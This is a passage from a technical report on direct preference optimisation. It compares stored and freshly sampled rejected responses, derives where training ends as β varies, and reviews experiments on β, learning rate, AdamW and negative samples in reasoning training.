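Once the policy has moved, the pair weights differ and two-sample DPO departs from SFT on the winners. An exact formula shows how. Take two samples y₁ and y₂, let p be the probability that the judge prefers y₁, and write δ = f(y₁) − f(y₂) for the difference in their log-ratios. If y₁ wins, the pair weight is σ(−βδ). If it loses, the weight is σ(βδ) and the push has the opposite sign. The average multiplier on s(y₁) − s(y₂) is then

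p · σ(−βδ) − (1 − p) · σ(βδ) = p − σ(βδ)

The last term is the preference probability that the policy's log-ratios imply. Averaging over the other sample gives the push on the logit of a response y:

2β · π_θ(y | x) · ( P(y) − Q(y) )

Q(y) is the rate at which y would beat the policy's samples according to the log-ratios. At the first step Q is one half for every response, and the formula reduces to SFT on the winners, doubled by the rejected half. As a response gains probability relative to the reference model, its Q rises and the upward push on its probability shrinks. SFT on freshly sampled winners lacks this correction because it behaves as if Q stayed at one half. Whether and where the correction stops two-sample training depends on β and on how consistent the judge is.

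When βΔ is small, the same linear approximation as in the fixed-chosen case gives

∇L_DPO ≈ β ( ∇L_SFT on the winners + (β/2) ∇D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) )

The relative strength of the KL penalty is again β/2, but the uneven correction to the weights of the chosen responses is gone, because swapping the winner and loser does not change the product Δ · ( s(y_w) − s(y_l) ). The product therefore does not depend on the judge's labels, and its average over independent samples is exactly twice the KL gradient.

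Suppose the reference is still (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), but training has moved the example policy from there to (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The table gives the pushes on A, B and C, again omitting the factor β/2.

| Pair weights | Chosen half | Rejected half |
|---|---|---|
| All one half (SFT on the winners, doubled) | −0.16, −0.09, +0.25 | −0.16, −0.09, +0.25 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | −0.15, −0.08, +0.24 | −0.14, −0.09, +0.23 |
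| DPO, β = 1 | −0.10, −0.04, +0.14 | −0.03, −0.06, +0.09 |

B now falls because the policy's typical sample has become better than B. At β = 0.1, the rejected half still has almost the same effect as the chosen half. At β = 1, the total push towards C is less than 50% of what it would be with equal weights, and the two halves no longer point in the same direction. The chosen half mainly lowers A, which has already fallen most relative to the reference, while the rejected half lowers B more.

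### On-policy sampling and negative gradients as separate ingredients

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, April 2024) investigates which features of preference training matter. It sorts methods by whether the policy generates new samples during training (on-policy sampling), whether each sample is used for several updates, and whether the method has a "negative gradient", meaning that it multiplies the gradient of some responses' likelihood by a negative number. Ordinary DPO has a negative gradient but no on-policy sampling, and the reverse is true of repeatedly fine-tuning on the best of the model's own samples.

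They began with a toy problem in which a response was ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100 and they knew the reward exactly. One reward function peaked at responses the reference policy rarely produced, and the other peaked near its most likely responses. They then trained language models on artificial preferences about length. In one case, shorter was always better. In another, the best length was the average in the data, about 203 tokens. In a third, they also skewed the preference data towards very short responses. Finally, they used a 1.4-billion-parameter model and AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human preferences.

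The experiments varied how on-policy a run was by changing how many samples the policy generated at once, while keeping the number of samples per update fixed. Larger collections contained more stale responses. Fresher samples gave better results when the best responses were unlikely under the reference policy, and the advantage was largest with the skewed data. When the best length was the average one, freshness made little difference. A second update on the same samples helped best-of-N training in the short-response task, but too much reuse hurt. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the influence of stale samples, did about as well with eight updates on the same samples as with one.

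To test the effect of negative gradients, they compared DPO and similar losses with maximum-likelihood training on stored data alone. The losses with a negative gradient converged faster and generally did better. The benefit was greatest when good responses were unlikely under the reference policy, and it added to the benefit of on-policy sampling. When the reference policy already gave good responses a high probability, supervised training could be enough.

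Tajwar and colleagues attribute both effects to the difference between mode-covering and mode-seeking objectives. Maximum likelihood minimises the forward KL divergence, from a target distribution to the policy. This becomes very large if the policy gives too little probability to any response that the target contains, so maximum likelihood spreads probability over all the good responses. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse divergence, from the policy to the target. This is an average over the policy's own responses, so probability can concentrate quickly on a subset of the good ones. The explanation concerns how the methods reach an optimum, since they should all reach the same one with full data coverage and unlimited computation.

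Whether a method has a negative gradient is a useful distinction for stored data, but a poor guide once the policy writes the rejected responses. Fixed-chosen online DPO has both on-policy sampling and a negative gradient, yet its first step is on average an SFT step. The first step of SFT on the winners points in the same direction as that of two-sample DPO, even though SFT has no negative gradient. A better guide is whether the labels depend on how good the policy's own samples are, because that determines whether the negative terms carry any information at the start.

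### Removing the correct or the incorrect samples in reinforcement learning

Researchers have tested the value of negative samples more directly in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. The usual method is to sample several solutions to a problem, give correct ones a reward of +1 and incorrect ones −1, and train the model to make the correct ones more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. Researchers can then remove either group from training and see what changes.

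In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared training with and without incorrect solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with four solutions per problem and averaged accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks. RAFT fine-tunes on the correct solutions only, and RAFT++ adds PPO's safeguards against stale samples. GRPO uses correct and incorrect solutions and scores each relative to the others for the same problem.

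| Method | Incorrect solutions used? | Qwen, accuracy (%) | Llama, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | no | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | no | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Iterative DPO | yes | 48.8 | – |

On Qwen, GRPO beat RAFT++ by only 0.2 points, while plain REINFORCE was worse than RAFT++ on both models. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, but then it slowed and GRPO overtook it. During that time, the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, fell much faster under RAFT++.

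The researchers also found that REINFORCE improved most when they dropped problems whose sampled solutions were all wrong. This is partly because the score has a mean of zero. If the model never solves a problem, every sample gets a reward of −1, so the average update is zero and training on the problem adds only noise. GRPO already excludes such problems, because each solution's reward relative to the others is zero when all of them fail. DPO would exclude them too if a program judged the solutions, since two wrong solutions would tie, but a preference judge would still pick one as better.

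Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, also ran the opposite ablation. One version of their training only reinforced correct solutions, and another only penalised incorrect ones. They measured Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 measures ordinary accuracy, while Pass@256 also shows whether the model can still find many different routes to an answer. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test set.

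| Training | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| Incorrect solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 |
| Both, correct ones weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 |

Penalising mistakes alone recovered nearly all of GRPO's gain in accuracy without losing any coverage at 256 attempts. The model trained only on correct solutions did worse than the untrained model from four attempts onwards, and its entropy dropped quickly. On AIME 2025, the untrained model solved 46.7 per cent of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 43.3 per cent for the positive-only version and 53.3 per cent for the negative-only version. The competition has only 30 problems, so these versions differ from the untrained model by one and two problems respectively. The experiments used only Qwen models, and accuracy declined when negative-only training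 continued for hundreds of steps, but not when correct solutions kept a small weight.

These results seem to contradict the symmetry between winners and losers, which also holds for right and wrong answers. Reinforcing correct solutions maximises the probability of a correct answer, and penalising incorrect ones minimises the probability of an incorrect answer. These probabilities sum to one, so both methods have the same expected gradient when they start from the same policy. Zhu and colleagues explain the results by looking at updates from single samples, which do differ between the methods. Raising the probability of one correct token lowers the probability of all the others, including tokens that would also have led to a correct answer. Lowering the probability of an incorrect token raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities.

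The three-response policy shows how both can be true. Suppose B and C are correct and A is wrong. Averaged over samples, reinforcing correct responses and penalising wrong ones both change the logits of A, B and C by (−0.25, +0.15, +0.10). But individual updates differ. Reinforcing a sample of B raises B by 0.7 and lowers C by 0.2, while reinforcing a sample of C lowers B by 0.3 and raises C by 0.8. Penalising A always raises B by 0.3 and C by 0.2. Positive-only training therefore makes the balance between the two correct answers fluctuate, and over many noisy steps one can displace the other. This probably accounts for some of the lost diversity.

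Implementation details probably account for more. Both teams used each batch for several updates, so some samples were stale, and both limited how far a single update could change a token's probability. Xiong and colleagues found that relaxing the upper limit kept entropy steadier and improved RAFT++ late in training. The relative weight of positive and negative samples also matters more when samples are stale. With fresh samples, changing that weight amounts to rescaling the rewards and shifting them by a constant, which does not alter the average direction of the update. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) shows that with samples from another policy, such a shift can make training more conservative about responses that the data cover poorly.

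The diversity results may only partly carry over to two-sample DPO. DPO gives the winner and loser of each pair the same weight, so it never trains on positives alone. Its pull towards the reference model also resists collapse, whereas the positive-only and negative-only runs of Zhu and colleagues had no KL penalty. A loser in DPO is only worse than its partner and may still be a good answer, while a wrong solution is wrong regardless of the other samples. Wrong solutions also vary in value, and *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that models learn more from near misses than from random errors.

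There is little direct evidence from preference tasks. In the mathematics experiments of Xiong and colleagues, iterative DPO did worse than RAFT on Qwen despite using incorrect solutions, but it ran on a different codebase and differed in other ways besides its use of negatives. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that weighted SFT with online AI feedback beat the online method of Guo and colleagues in evaluations by GPT-4-Turbo and on MT-bench, a test of conversational ability. The judge providing the online feedback gave numerical rewards instead of choosing between two responses, so the improvement could come from the richer feedback rather than the change of loss.

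## Setting β: where training ends and how fast it gets there

The coefficient β helps determine the distribution the policy would converge to if training continued indefinitely. It also multiplies the gradient, so it affects how close to that distribution a run gets. In fixed-chosen online DPO, a small β brings the end point close to that of SFT. But with plain gradient descent and an unchanged learning rate, a small β also slows training so much that the policy may hardly leave the reference model. Someone who looks only at the finished model could mistake this for strong regularisation.

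The end points below apply to a policy that can represent any distribution over the responses to each prompt. A real network shares its parameters across prompts and trains for a limited time, so it may stop well short of these end points.

### The end point with stored rejected responses

Write π_w for the distribution of the chosen responses to a prompt and π_l for that of the rejected ones. Theorem 4.3 of Pan and colleagues gives the policy that minimises the DPO loss on stored pairs, provided that the two responses in a pair are independent given the prompt:

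π_DPO(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · ( π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x) )^(1/β)

They prove it with a functional derivative, but there is a shorter route. Take any two responses a and b. The data contain a as chosen and b as rejected with frequency π_w(a)π_l(b), and the reverse with frequency π_w(b)π_l(a). For these two responses, DPO is a logistic regression that predicts which of them is the chosen one. The best prediction has log-odds equal to the log of the ratio of the two frequencies:

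β( f(a) − f(b) ) = log( π_w(a)/π_l(a) ) − log( π_w(b)/π_l(b) )

Setting f(y) to (1/β) log( π_w(y)/π_l(y) ) plus a constant satisfies this for all pairs of responses at once, which gives the theorem. The derivation does not need the Bradley–Terry model.

The exponent 1/β makes the result very sensitive to β. Suppose three responses A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the chosen responses follow π_w = (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). If the stored rejected responses come from the reference model, C is 3.5 times as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones. At β = 1 the optimum is exactly π_w, a case Pan and colleagues point out. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, and 3.5¹⁰ is about 276,000. The optimum then gives C all of the probability except about one part in 11 million.

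Below β = 1, the policy goes beyond imitating the chosen responses and concentrates on those most over-represented among them. If C is the best of the three, the policy at β = 0.1 is better than the average chosen response but no better than the best one. Pan and colleagues use the β = 1 case to argue that a model should not be expected to produce much better responses than the chosen ones, but their formula supports a weaker claim.

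### The end point with fresh rejected responses

In fixed-chosen online DPO, the rejected responses follow the policy itself, so π_l changes along with it. Training can stop only where the policy is already the optimum for its own samples. Putting π in place of both π_DPO and π_l in the theorem gives

π^(1 + 1/β) ∝ π_ref · π_w^(1/β)

and therefore

π(y | x) ∝ π_w(y | x)^(1/(1+β)) · π_ref(y | x)^(β/(1+β))

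This formula and everything derived from it below are the report's own working. The end point is a weighted geometric average of the chosen distribution π_w and the reference model. It approaches π_w, which is also the optimum of SFT, as β goes to zero, and the reference model as β grows. Training has no other stopping point, because for any given set of rejected samples the loss is convex in the policy's logits, so a zero gradient means a minimum. With small steps, a free policy also reaches the end point, because the response most over-represented relative to it always has a falling logit and the most under-represented one always has a rising logit.

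The table compares the two sources of rejected responses, with probabilities for A, B and C.

| β | Rejected responses from the current policy | Rejected responses stored from the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12, 0.22, 0.66 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.20, 0.27, 0.54 | 0.01, 0.05, 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.27, 0.29, 0.44 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.46, 0.31, 0.24 | 0.45, 0.31, 0.24 |

At β = 10, it makes almost no difference whether the rejected responses are stored or freshly sampled. At β = 0.1, the run with fresh rejected responses would end near the chosen distribution, while the run with stored ones would produce C practically every time, even though both use the same chosen responses, reference model and loss. Stored rejected responses keep lowering the probability of A and B however rare they have become, whereas fresh ones stop doing so once the policy seldom generates A or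 B.

The formula also shows that treating fixed-chosen DPO as SFT with a KL penalty of strength β/2 underestimates how far from π_w it ends. In the example at β = 0.1, SFT with that penalty would end at about (0.11, 0.21, 0.68), only half as far from π_w as the true end point. The other half of the shift comes from the uneven weights of the chosen responses, which the penalty formula leaves out. To reproduce the end point of a fixed-chosen run, an explicit penalty should therefore have a strength of about β, at least when β is small.

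Real preference data complicate this, because most datasets have only one chosen response per prompt. Then π_w puts all its mass on that response, and so does the end point, whatever the value of β. A free policy would memorise the dataset even at β = 10, although a large β would slow it down as the pair weights fell. More generally, any response that is never chosen ends with a probability of zero, even if it is excellent. In practice this does not happen, because training is short and updates on one prompt also affect the others. The three-response example is therefore closer to a group of similar prompts, which the model treats much alike, than to a single prompt.

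### The end point when a judge labels two samples

Theorem 4.3 doesn't apply to two-sample online DPO, because a winner and a loser from the same comparison are not independent. But the formula from the previous section, in which the push on a pair is proportional to p − σ(βδ), gives the answer directly. The push disappears when the policy's implied preference equals the judge's. If the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model with reward r, this happens for every pair at

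π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β )

This is the KL-regularised optimum that the DPO derivation starts from. It does not depend on the distribution the two samples came from, provided that every response is sampled often enough. Training on stored pairs with the same kind of labels leads to the same optimum, so going online changes only how efficiently a free policy gets there.

Using Theorem 4.3 here would give the wrong distribution. Suppose the reference model writes A and B equally often and the judge prefers A to B in 90 per cent of comparisons. At β = 1, the correct end point gives A a probability of 0.90. A makes up 70 per cent of the winners and 30 per cent of the losers, since some comparisons pair a response with itself. Inserting these shares into the theorem gives A a probability of 0.84.

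In the three-response example, suppose the rewards of A, B and C are −1.61, −0.41 and 1.25, the logarithms of π_w/π_ref. The judge then prefers C to A in 95 per cent of comparisons, and the end points are exactly those in the right-hand column of the table. Lowering β therefore moves the policy towards the single response with the highest reward, unlike training with fixed chosen responses, where the dataset limits this movement.

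The end point also depends on how consistent the judge is. Halving the judge's log-odds for every pair has the same effect on the end point as doubling β, so a noisier judge leaves the policy closer to the reference model. A judge that always gives the same verdict on the same pair has infinite log-odds. No finite margin can match them, so the policy keeps concentrating on the judge's favourite response at any β. A language model judge comes close to this when it runs without random sampling and its verdicts are averaged over both orders of each pair. In such a run, the length of training and the falling pair weights limit how far the policy moves.

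### Overshooting when samples change once per round

Generating responses in large batches is cheaper than generating them at every step, so some schemes work in rounds. At the start of a round, they copy the current policy, use the copy as the reference model and generate all the rejected responses from it. The self-play method SPIN has this form. If training then minimised the loss completely before the next round, Theorem 4.3 would give

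π_(k+1) ∝ π_k · ( π_w/π_k )^(1/β)

Let g_k = log π_k − log π_w be the log-gap between the policy and the chosen distribution, up to a constant. Taking logarithms gives

g_(k+1) = (1 − 1/β) · g_k

| β | Factor on the gap per round | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | the policy approaches π_w steadily |
| 1 | 0 | it reaches π_w in one round |
| 0.75 | −0.33 | it overshoots but settles |
| 0.5 | −1 | it alternates between two distributions |
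| 0.1 | −9 | each overshoot is nine times as large as the last |

Overshooting starts below β = 1, and below β = 1/2 it grows from round to round. In the example at β = 0.5, the policy moves from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.01, 0.05, 0.94) in the first round and returns to its starting point in the second. At β = 0.1, the policy produces C almost exclusively after one round. C is then far more common among the rejected responses than among the chosen ones, so the second round puts almost all the probability on A, the least common response in the chosen data.

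Convergence is worse when training keeps the original reference model and renews only the rejected responses. The end point is the geometric average described above, but each complete minimisation multiplies the policy's distance from it, in log-probability, by −1/β. The policy therefore overshoots at every β and converges only when β > 1.

Training that renews the samples at every step avoids this because the policy moves only slightly between one set of samples and the next. A scheme that works in rounds can also avoid it by stopping each round early. If a round makes only a fraction c of the change in log-probabilities that full minimisation would make, and the reference is renewed too, the factor becomes 1 − c/β. At β = 0.1, the policy then overshoots if c is above about 0.1, and the overshoots grow if c is above about 0.2. These thresholds are rough guides because gradient descent doesn't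 move in a straight line between distributions. They suggest shorter rounds when β is small, although the weaker regularisation may seem to allow longer ones.

### The gradient shrinks with β

Once β is small, lowering it further hardly changes the distance to the end point but greatly increases the number of steps needed to cover it. Suppose the example policy has one logit per response and trains on fixed chosen responses with a learning rate of 1. The first step raises C's logit relative to A's by 0.45β. At that initial pace, reaching the end point would take about 58 steps at β = 0.1 and about 6,400 at β = 0.001. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.001 raises C's final probability only from 0.66 to 0.70.

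Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, measured the effect of β on language models trained with stored pairs. The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open model with four billion parameters, on HelpSteer3, a public dataset of human preferences. Training updated only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to a frozen model. The optimiser was stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which multiplies the gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the parameters. The learning rate was 0.0002 for every β.

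At the first logged step, the average gradient size was proportional to β to within about 2 per cent over a twentyfold range of β. The table gives some of the results after training. Its last two columns show two calculated quantities, β times the mean margin and the margin given by a formula explained below.

| β | KL divergence per token | Mean margin Δ | β × mean margin | Margin from the stopping formula |
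|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 | 0.01 | – |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 | 0.03 | – |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 0.38 | 461 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 | 0.75 | 275 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 | 1.2 | 105 |
| 0.075 | 0.07 | 22 | 1.6 | 64 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 | 3.7 | 21 |

The divergence peaked at β between 0.0025 and 0.003 and almost disappeared at 0.0005. It would have risen steadily as β fell if β only controlled how strongly the reference model held the policy back. Kruzhilov repeated most settings with two to five random seeds, and the spread between seeds was small compared with these differences. The values at 0.3 come from a single run.

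### A formula for where saturation stops a run

Kruzhilov explains the peak with a simple model of one preference pair. The derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the margin has size βσ(−βΔ). Suppose that training effectively stops once this falls below a tolerance τ, which stands for gradient noise, the falling learning rate and the limited number of steps. Setting βσ(−βΔ) = τ gives

Δ\* = (1/β) · log( β/τ − 1 ), for β > 2τ

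If β is below 2τ, the derivative is already below the tolerance at the start and the pair hardly moves. The margin is largest at β ≈ 4.6τ and shrinks beyond that. The observed peak implies τ ≈ 0.0006. At β = 0.01, the formula then gives

Δ\* = 100 × log(15.7) ≈ 275 nats

and at β = 0.1

Δ\* = 10 × log(165.7) ≈ 51 nats

The corresponding values of βΔ are 2.75 and 5.1, far outside the linear regime. The measured averages are lower, but β times the mean margin still rises above 1 between β = 0.01 and β = 0.04. The average pair is therefore furthest outside the linear regime at the larger values of β, which keep the policy closest to the reference model.

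The formula describes the shape of the curve better than its height. At β = 0.01, the mean margin was 75, about a quarter of the predicted value. Five per cent of the validation pairs had margins above 321. Kruzhilov calls the formula an idealised ceiling for one pair and adds a free scale factor of about 0.35 to fit the mean. The tolerance comes from the sweep that the formula is meant to explain, so the close fit is not an independent test.

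At very small β, the formula can also mislead readers about why a run stopped. The run at β = 0.001 lies below the threshold of 2τ, yet its divergence was higher than in the run at β = 0.02. It was still moving when training ended, and a longer run or a higher learning rate would probably have taken it further. In the model, τ is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so raising the learning rate moves the peak to a smaller β. There is no reason to expect a peak near 0.0025 with another optimiser, dataset or training length.

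### What carries over to online training

Kruzhilov ran these experiments only on stored pairs. The factor β in front of the gradient comes from the loss and does not depend on where the responses came from, so training also starts slowly at small β in both online schemes. With SGD, dividing β by ten and multiplying the learning rate by ten leaves the expected first step unchanged.

The stopping formula is harder to transfer. With a single stored label per pair, a larger margin always lowers the loss, so training slows only as the pair weights approach zero. In fixed-chosen online DPO, training can end while the weights are close to one half, because the chosen and rejected halves of the gradient cancel. At the example's end point for β = 0.1, the largest possible margin is 2.6 and the smallest pair weight is 0.44. The formula's 51 nats would be irrelevant to such a policy. The formula may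 be more relevant when each prompt has only one chosen response and the policy can memorise it, or when a two-sample run uses a very consistent judge.

Fixed-chosen online DPO probably still has a peak in divergence from the reference model when β varies at a fixed learning rate and training length. When β is above the peak, raising it lowers the divergence because the end point of training moves towards the reference. In the example, the end point's KL divergence from the reference falls from 0.63 as β approaches zero to 0.54 at β = 0.1 and 0.18 at β = 1. When β is below the peak, training stops before the policy gets far enough for the end point to limit the divergence. A sweep that also varies training length can separate the two causes, because more training raises the divergence below the peak and barely changes it above.

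### The limit as β goes to zero

The ordinary DPO loss becomes useless at β = 0, because it equals log 2 for every policy and has no gradient. Kruzhilov avoids this by subtracting log 2 and dividing by β:

L_norm = (1/β) · log( (1 + e^(−βΔ)) / 2 )

For any positive β, this loss has the same minimum as DPO, and SGD takes the same steps if the learning rate is β times the one used for DPO. As β goes to zero, the loss approaches −Δ/2 and every pair weight stays at one half. The effect on training depends on the sampling scheme.

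| Scheme | Effect of the limiting loss |
|---|---|
| Stored pairs | pushes the margins up without limit |
| Fixed-chosen online DPO | on average, an SFT step on the chosen responses at every step |
| Two-sample online DPO | on average, a policy-gradient step with the win rate as the reward |

The divided loss thus makes a small β usable in the fixed-chosen scheme, but SFT would give the same result on average with less compute. For stored pairs, Kruzhilov found the run at β = 0 less stable than those with a positive β, as expected from a loss with no lower bound.

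### What AdamW hides

Most language model training uses AdamW rather than SGD, which removes most of the effect of β on speed. AdamW divides a running average m of the gradient by the square root of a running average v of its square. With the factor β taken out of both averages, the size of the step for each parameter is

η · m / ( √v + ε/β )

where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant, 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch, that prevents division by zero. As long as ε/β is much smaller than √v, β cancels.

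Kruzhilov used training logs to estimate the β at which ε halves the step. At the start of training it was about 0.00001 for a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters and 0.0000007 for Qwen3-4B, and it fell further as the gradients grew. Common values such as 0.01 and 0.1 are at least several hundred times higher. Experiments with AdamW on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset labelled by GPT-4, were consistent with these estimates. Qwen3-4B stayed close to the reference model at β = 0.000001 and below, but clearly learned at β = 0.001.

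With AdamW, β therefore looks more like a pure regularisation setting than it does in the loss itself. AdamW also offsets part of the slowdown later in training. If all the pair weights fall to 0.05, the gradient becomes ten times smaller than at the start, but AdamW restores the step size once its running averages have caught up. It doesn't change the relative weights of the pairs, so a pair with a large margin still counts for less than one with a small margin. It also doesn't cancel β when the loss contains another term, such as SFT on the chosen responses, because β then sets the relative size of the two gradients. Large values of ε and gradient clipping, which caps the gradient's overall length, can also restore some of the dependence on β.

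Pan and colleagues used β = 0.1 in their fixed-chosen online run. They trained with AdamW, so the factor of β/2 in front of the SFT gradient would hardly have affected their step size. Over two epochs, the learning rate rose to a peak of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and then fell. Such a schedule can end a run before the policy gets near any end point. The run's result is then evidence about early training, where fixed-chosen DPO and SFT are expected to be most alike.

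### Equal losses can hide different policies

The DPO loss depends only on the product of β and the margin, which is the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. A margin of 100 at β = 0.01 gives the same loss, 0.31, as a margin of 50 at β = 0.02. Loss is therefore not a fair basis for ranking values of β in a sweep.

Kruzhilov found pairs of real runs in which this happened. Two Qwen3-4B runs on UltraFeedback had the same product of β and learning rate, so with SGD their first steps had the same expected size. Their validation losses differed by at most about 0.005 from the first epoch onwards. The other measurements, averaged over four seeds, differed widely.

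| β | Learning rate | Validation loss | KL divergence per token | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.521 | 0.81 | 48.6 |
| 0.02 | 0.0005 | 0.522 | 0.28 | 62.4 |

AlpacaEval 2 tests instruction following by having a language model compare answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and these win rates are corrected for length. In this pair, the policy that stayed closer to the reference did much better. On HelpSteer3, a similar pair of runs differed about tenfold in divergence. Matched runs do not always have near-identical loss curves, however. On HH-RLHF, a noisier set of human preferences, the validation losses of two matched runs differed by up to 0.03.

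In online training, each run also generates its own rejected responses, so comparing losses between runs is even less informative. Margins in nats, divergence from the reference and the quality of generated answers are better measures of what changed.

### Earlier evidence on the strength of the reference model

Before anyone had separated these effects, practitioners chose β mainly by trying several values. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) did this in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* for two 7-billion-parameter models trained on stored UltraFeedback pairs. The table gives length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2, with each model's starting point as the reference.

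| β | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate output |

The best values of β were well below 0.1, the setting that the developers of Zephyr and Tulu 2 had used for the same models. But they were close to the values at which performance fell, and for Tulu 2, halving the best β made the model worse than before training. Liu and colleagues looked for the cause in individual tokens and found that at small β, a few had become far less probable, in some cases by a factor of about 22,000 on average. A constraint on whole responses evidently allowed extreme changes to single tokens. The token that ends a response had lost the most probability, and outputs grew longer.

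They also tried stronger models as the reference. Mistral 7B scored 16.25 with itself as the reference and 20.25 with a better instruction-tuned version of the same base model. Tulu 2, which derives from Llama 2, improved slightly with Llama 3 70B as the reference, to 11.17, but ended up worse than before training with the Mistral reference. The best β for both successful combinations was 1.0, up to a hundred times the best value when the model was its own reference.

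The end-point formulas suggest that this is because a large β keeps the optimum close to the reference model, which hurts if the reference is the model that needs improving and helps if it is a better model. They do not explain why only related models helped. Liu and colleagues suspect that the two models need to be similar, but they had no good way to measure similarity.

When online training uses a separate reference, the policy, which is initialised from the SFT model, also differs from the reference at the first step. The log-ratios are therefore non-zero from the start, so the pair weights already vary and the rejected samples immediately pull the policy towards the reference. With a large β and a strong reference, this pull may be what makes the run useful.

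These experiments, all from 2024, used stored pairs, models of about 7 billion parameters or fewer, and a language model as the judge. They are good evidence that performance can depend sharply on β, but not that 0.01 or 0.02 is the right value for another run.

### Sweeping β and the learning rate together

A sweep over β at a single learning rate cannot show whether a poor result came from where training ends or how fast it gets there. The following procedure separates the two effects with a moderate amount of compute.

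1. **Find a learning rate for SFT.** Train on the chosen responses alone at three learning rates, for example a factor of three apart. For fixed-chosen online DPO, these runs also serve as the β = 0 end of the sweep. For two-sample DPO, use fresh winners.

2. **Convert the learning rate.** With SGD, fixed-chosen DPO takes the same expected first step as SFT if its learning rate is 2/β times as high. An SFT rate of 0.00001 becomes 0.0002 at β = 0.1 and 0.002 at β = 0.01. For two-sample DPO, use 1/β times the SFT rate, because the rejected half doubles the gradient. With AdamW, start from the SFT rate at every β. The noise from the rejected samples makes AdamW's steps somewhat less effective, so the best rate may turn out to be higher.

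3. **Run a coarse grid.** Three values of β, such as 0.01, 0.1 and 1, with three converted learning rates each make nine runs. A subset of the prompts is enough at this stage. Keep the number of steps, the sampling temperature and the interval between new samples the same, since each of them can change the result by itself.

4. **Record movement in nats.** At several checkpoints, measure the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses separately, the divergence from the reference on fresh samples, and the distribution of βΔ. Use the loss only to check that an individual run is behaving normally.

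5. **Check whether the runs have finished moving.** Continue the best run at each β for as long again at a constant learning rate. A falling learning rate brings every run to a halt, whether or not the policy is near its end point. If the divergence and log-ratios keep changing, the comparison between values of β is still partly a comparison of speeds.

6. **Choose by the quality of the answers.** Compare generated responses on held-out prompts, and repeat the best few settings with other random seeds. If two settings produce answers of similar quality, the one with the smaller divergence has probably changed less of the model's other behaviour.

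If the best β is at the edge of the grid, extending the grid makes sense only if the new values could produce a useful result. In fixed-chosen online DPO, lowering β brings the run closer to SFT, which the first three runs have already tested. In two-sample DPO, lowering β lets the policy concentrate further on what the judge prefers, so the evaluation should also check response length and variety, and use a different judge from the one in training.

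## Choosing where the rejected responses come from

Besides β and the learning rate, someone setting up a run has to choose which model generates the rejected responses. The current model can generate them during training, or the starting model can generate them once beforehand. A smaller model can also generate them with less compute. If the pipeline already samples several candidates per prompt and uses the best as the chosen response, the rejected response can be the worst of the remaining candidates or a random one of them.

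These sources have different effects from the first training step onward. At that step, every pair weight is one half, so the average effect of the rejected responses depends only on their mean score (the gradient of their log-probability).

| Source of the rejected response | Cost | Average effect of the rejected half at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Current model, plain samples | one generation per prompt at every step | none |
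| Starting model, stored plain samples | one generation per prompt, before training | none at first, then a push away from the starting model |
| Smaller model, stored | the same, but cheaper | lowers what the smaller model writes more often than the policy does |
| Worst of k candidates from the current model | k generations and k quality scores | lowers the responses most likely to come last |
| Random one of the other k − 1 candidates | k generations and k quality scores | a small extra push in the same direction as the chosen half |

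One argument for sampling rejected responses from the model itself is that DPO gives no direct signal against a fault of the model's that never appears in them. Kim and colleagues prove that the DPO loss constrains a policy only on responses that occur in the data. A policy that can represent any distribution may therefore behave in any way on other responses and still minimise the loss. However, a real network generalises between responses. When the same researchers took one training step on a single pair, a response that resembled the chosen one also became noticeably more likely.

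### The worst candidate or a random one

Pan and colleagues cite experiments by Khaki and colleagues (2024), who drew several candidate responses per prompt and always used the best as the chosen response. Pairing this response with the worst candidate or with a random one gave similar performance on several tasks.

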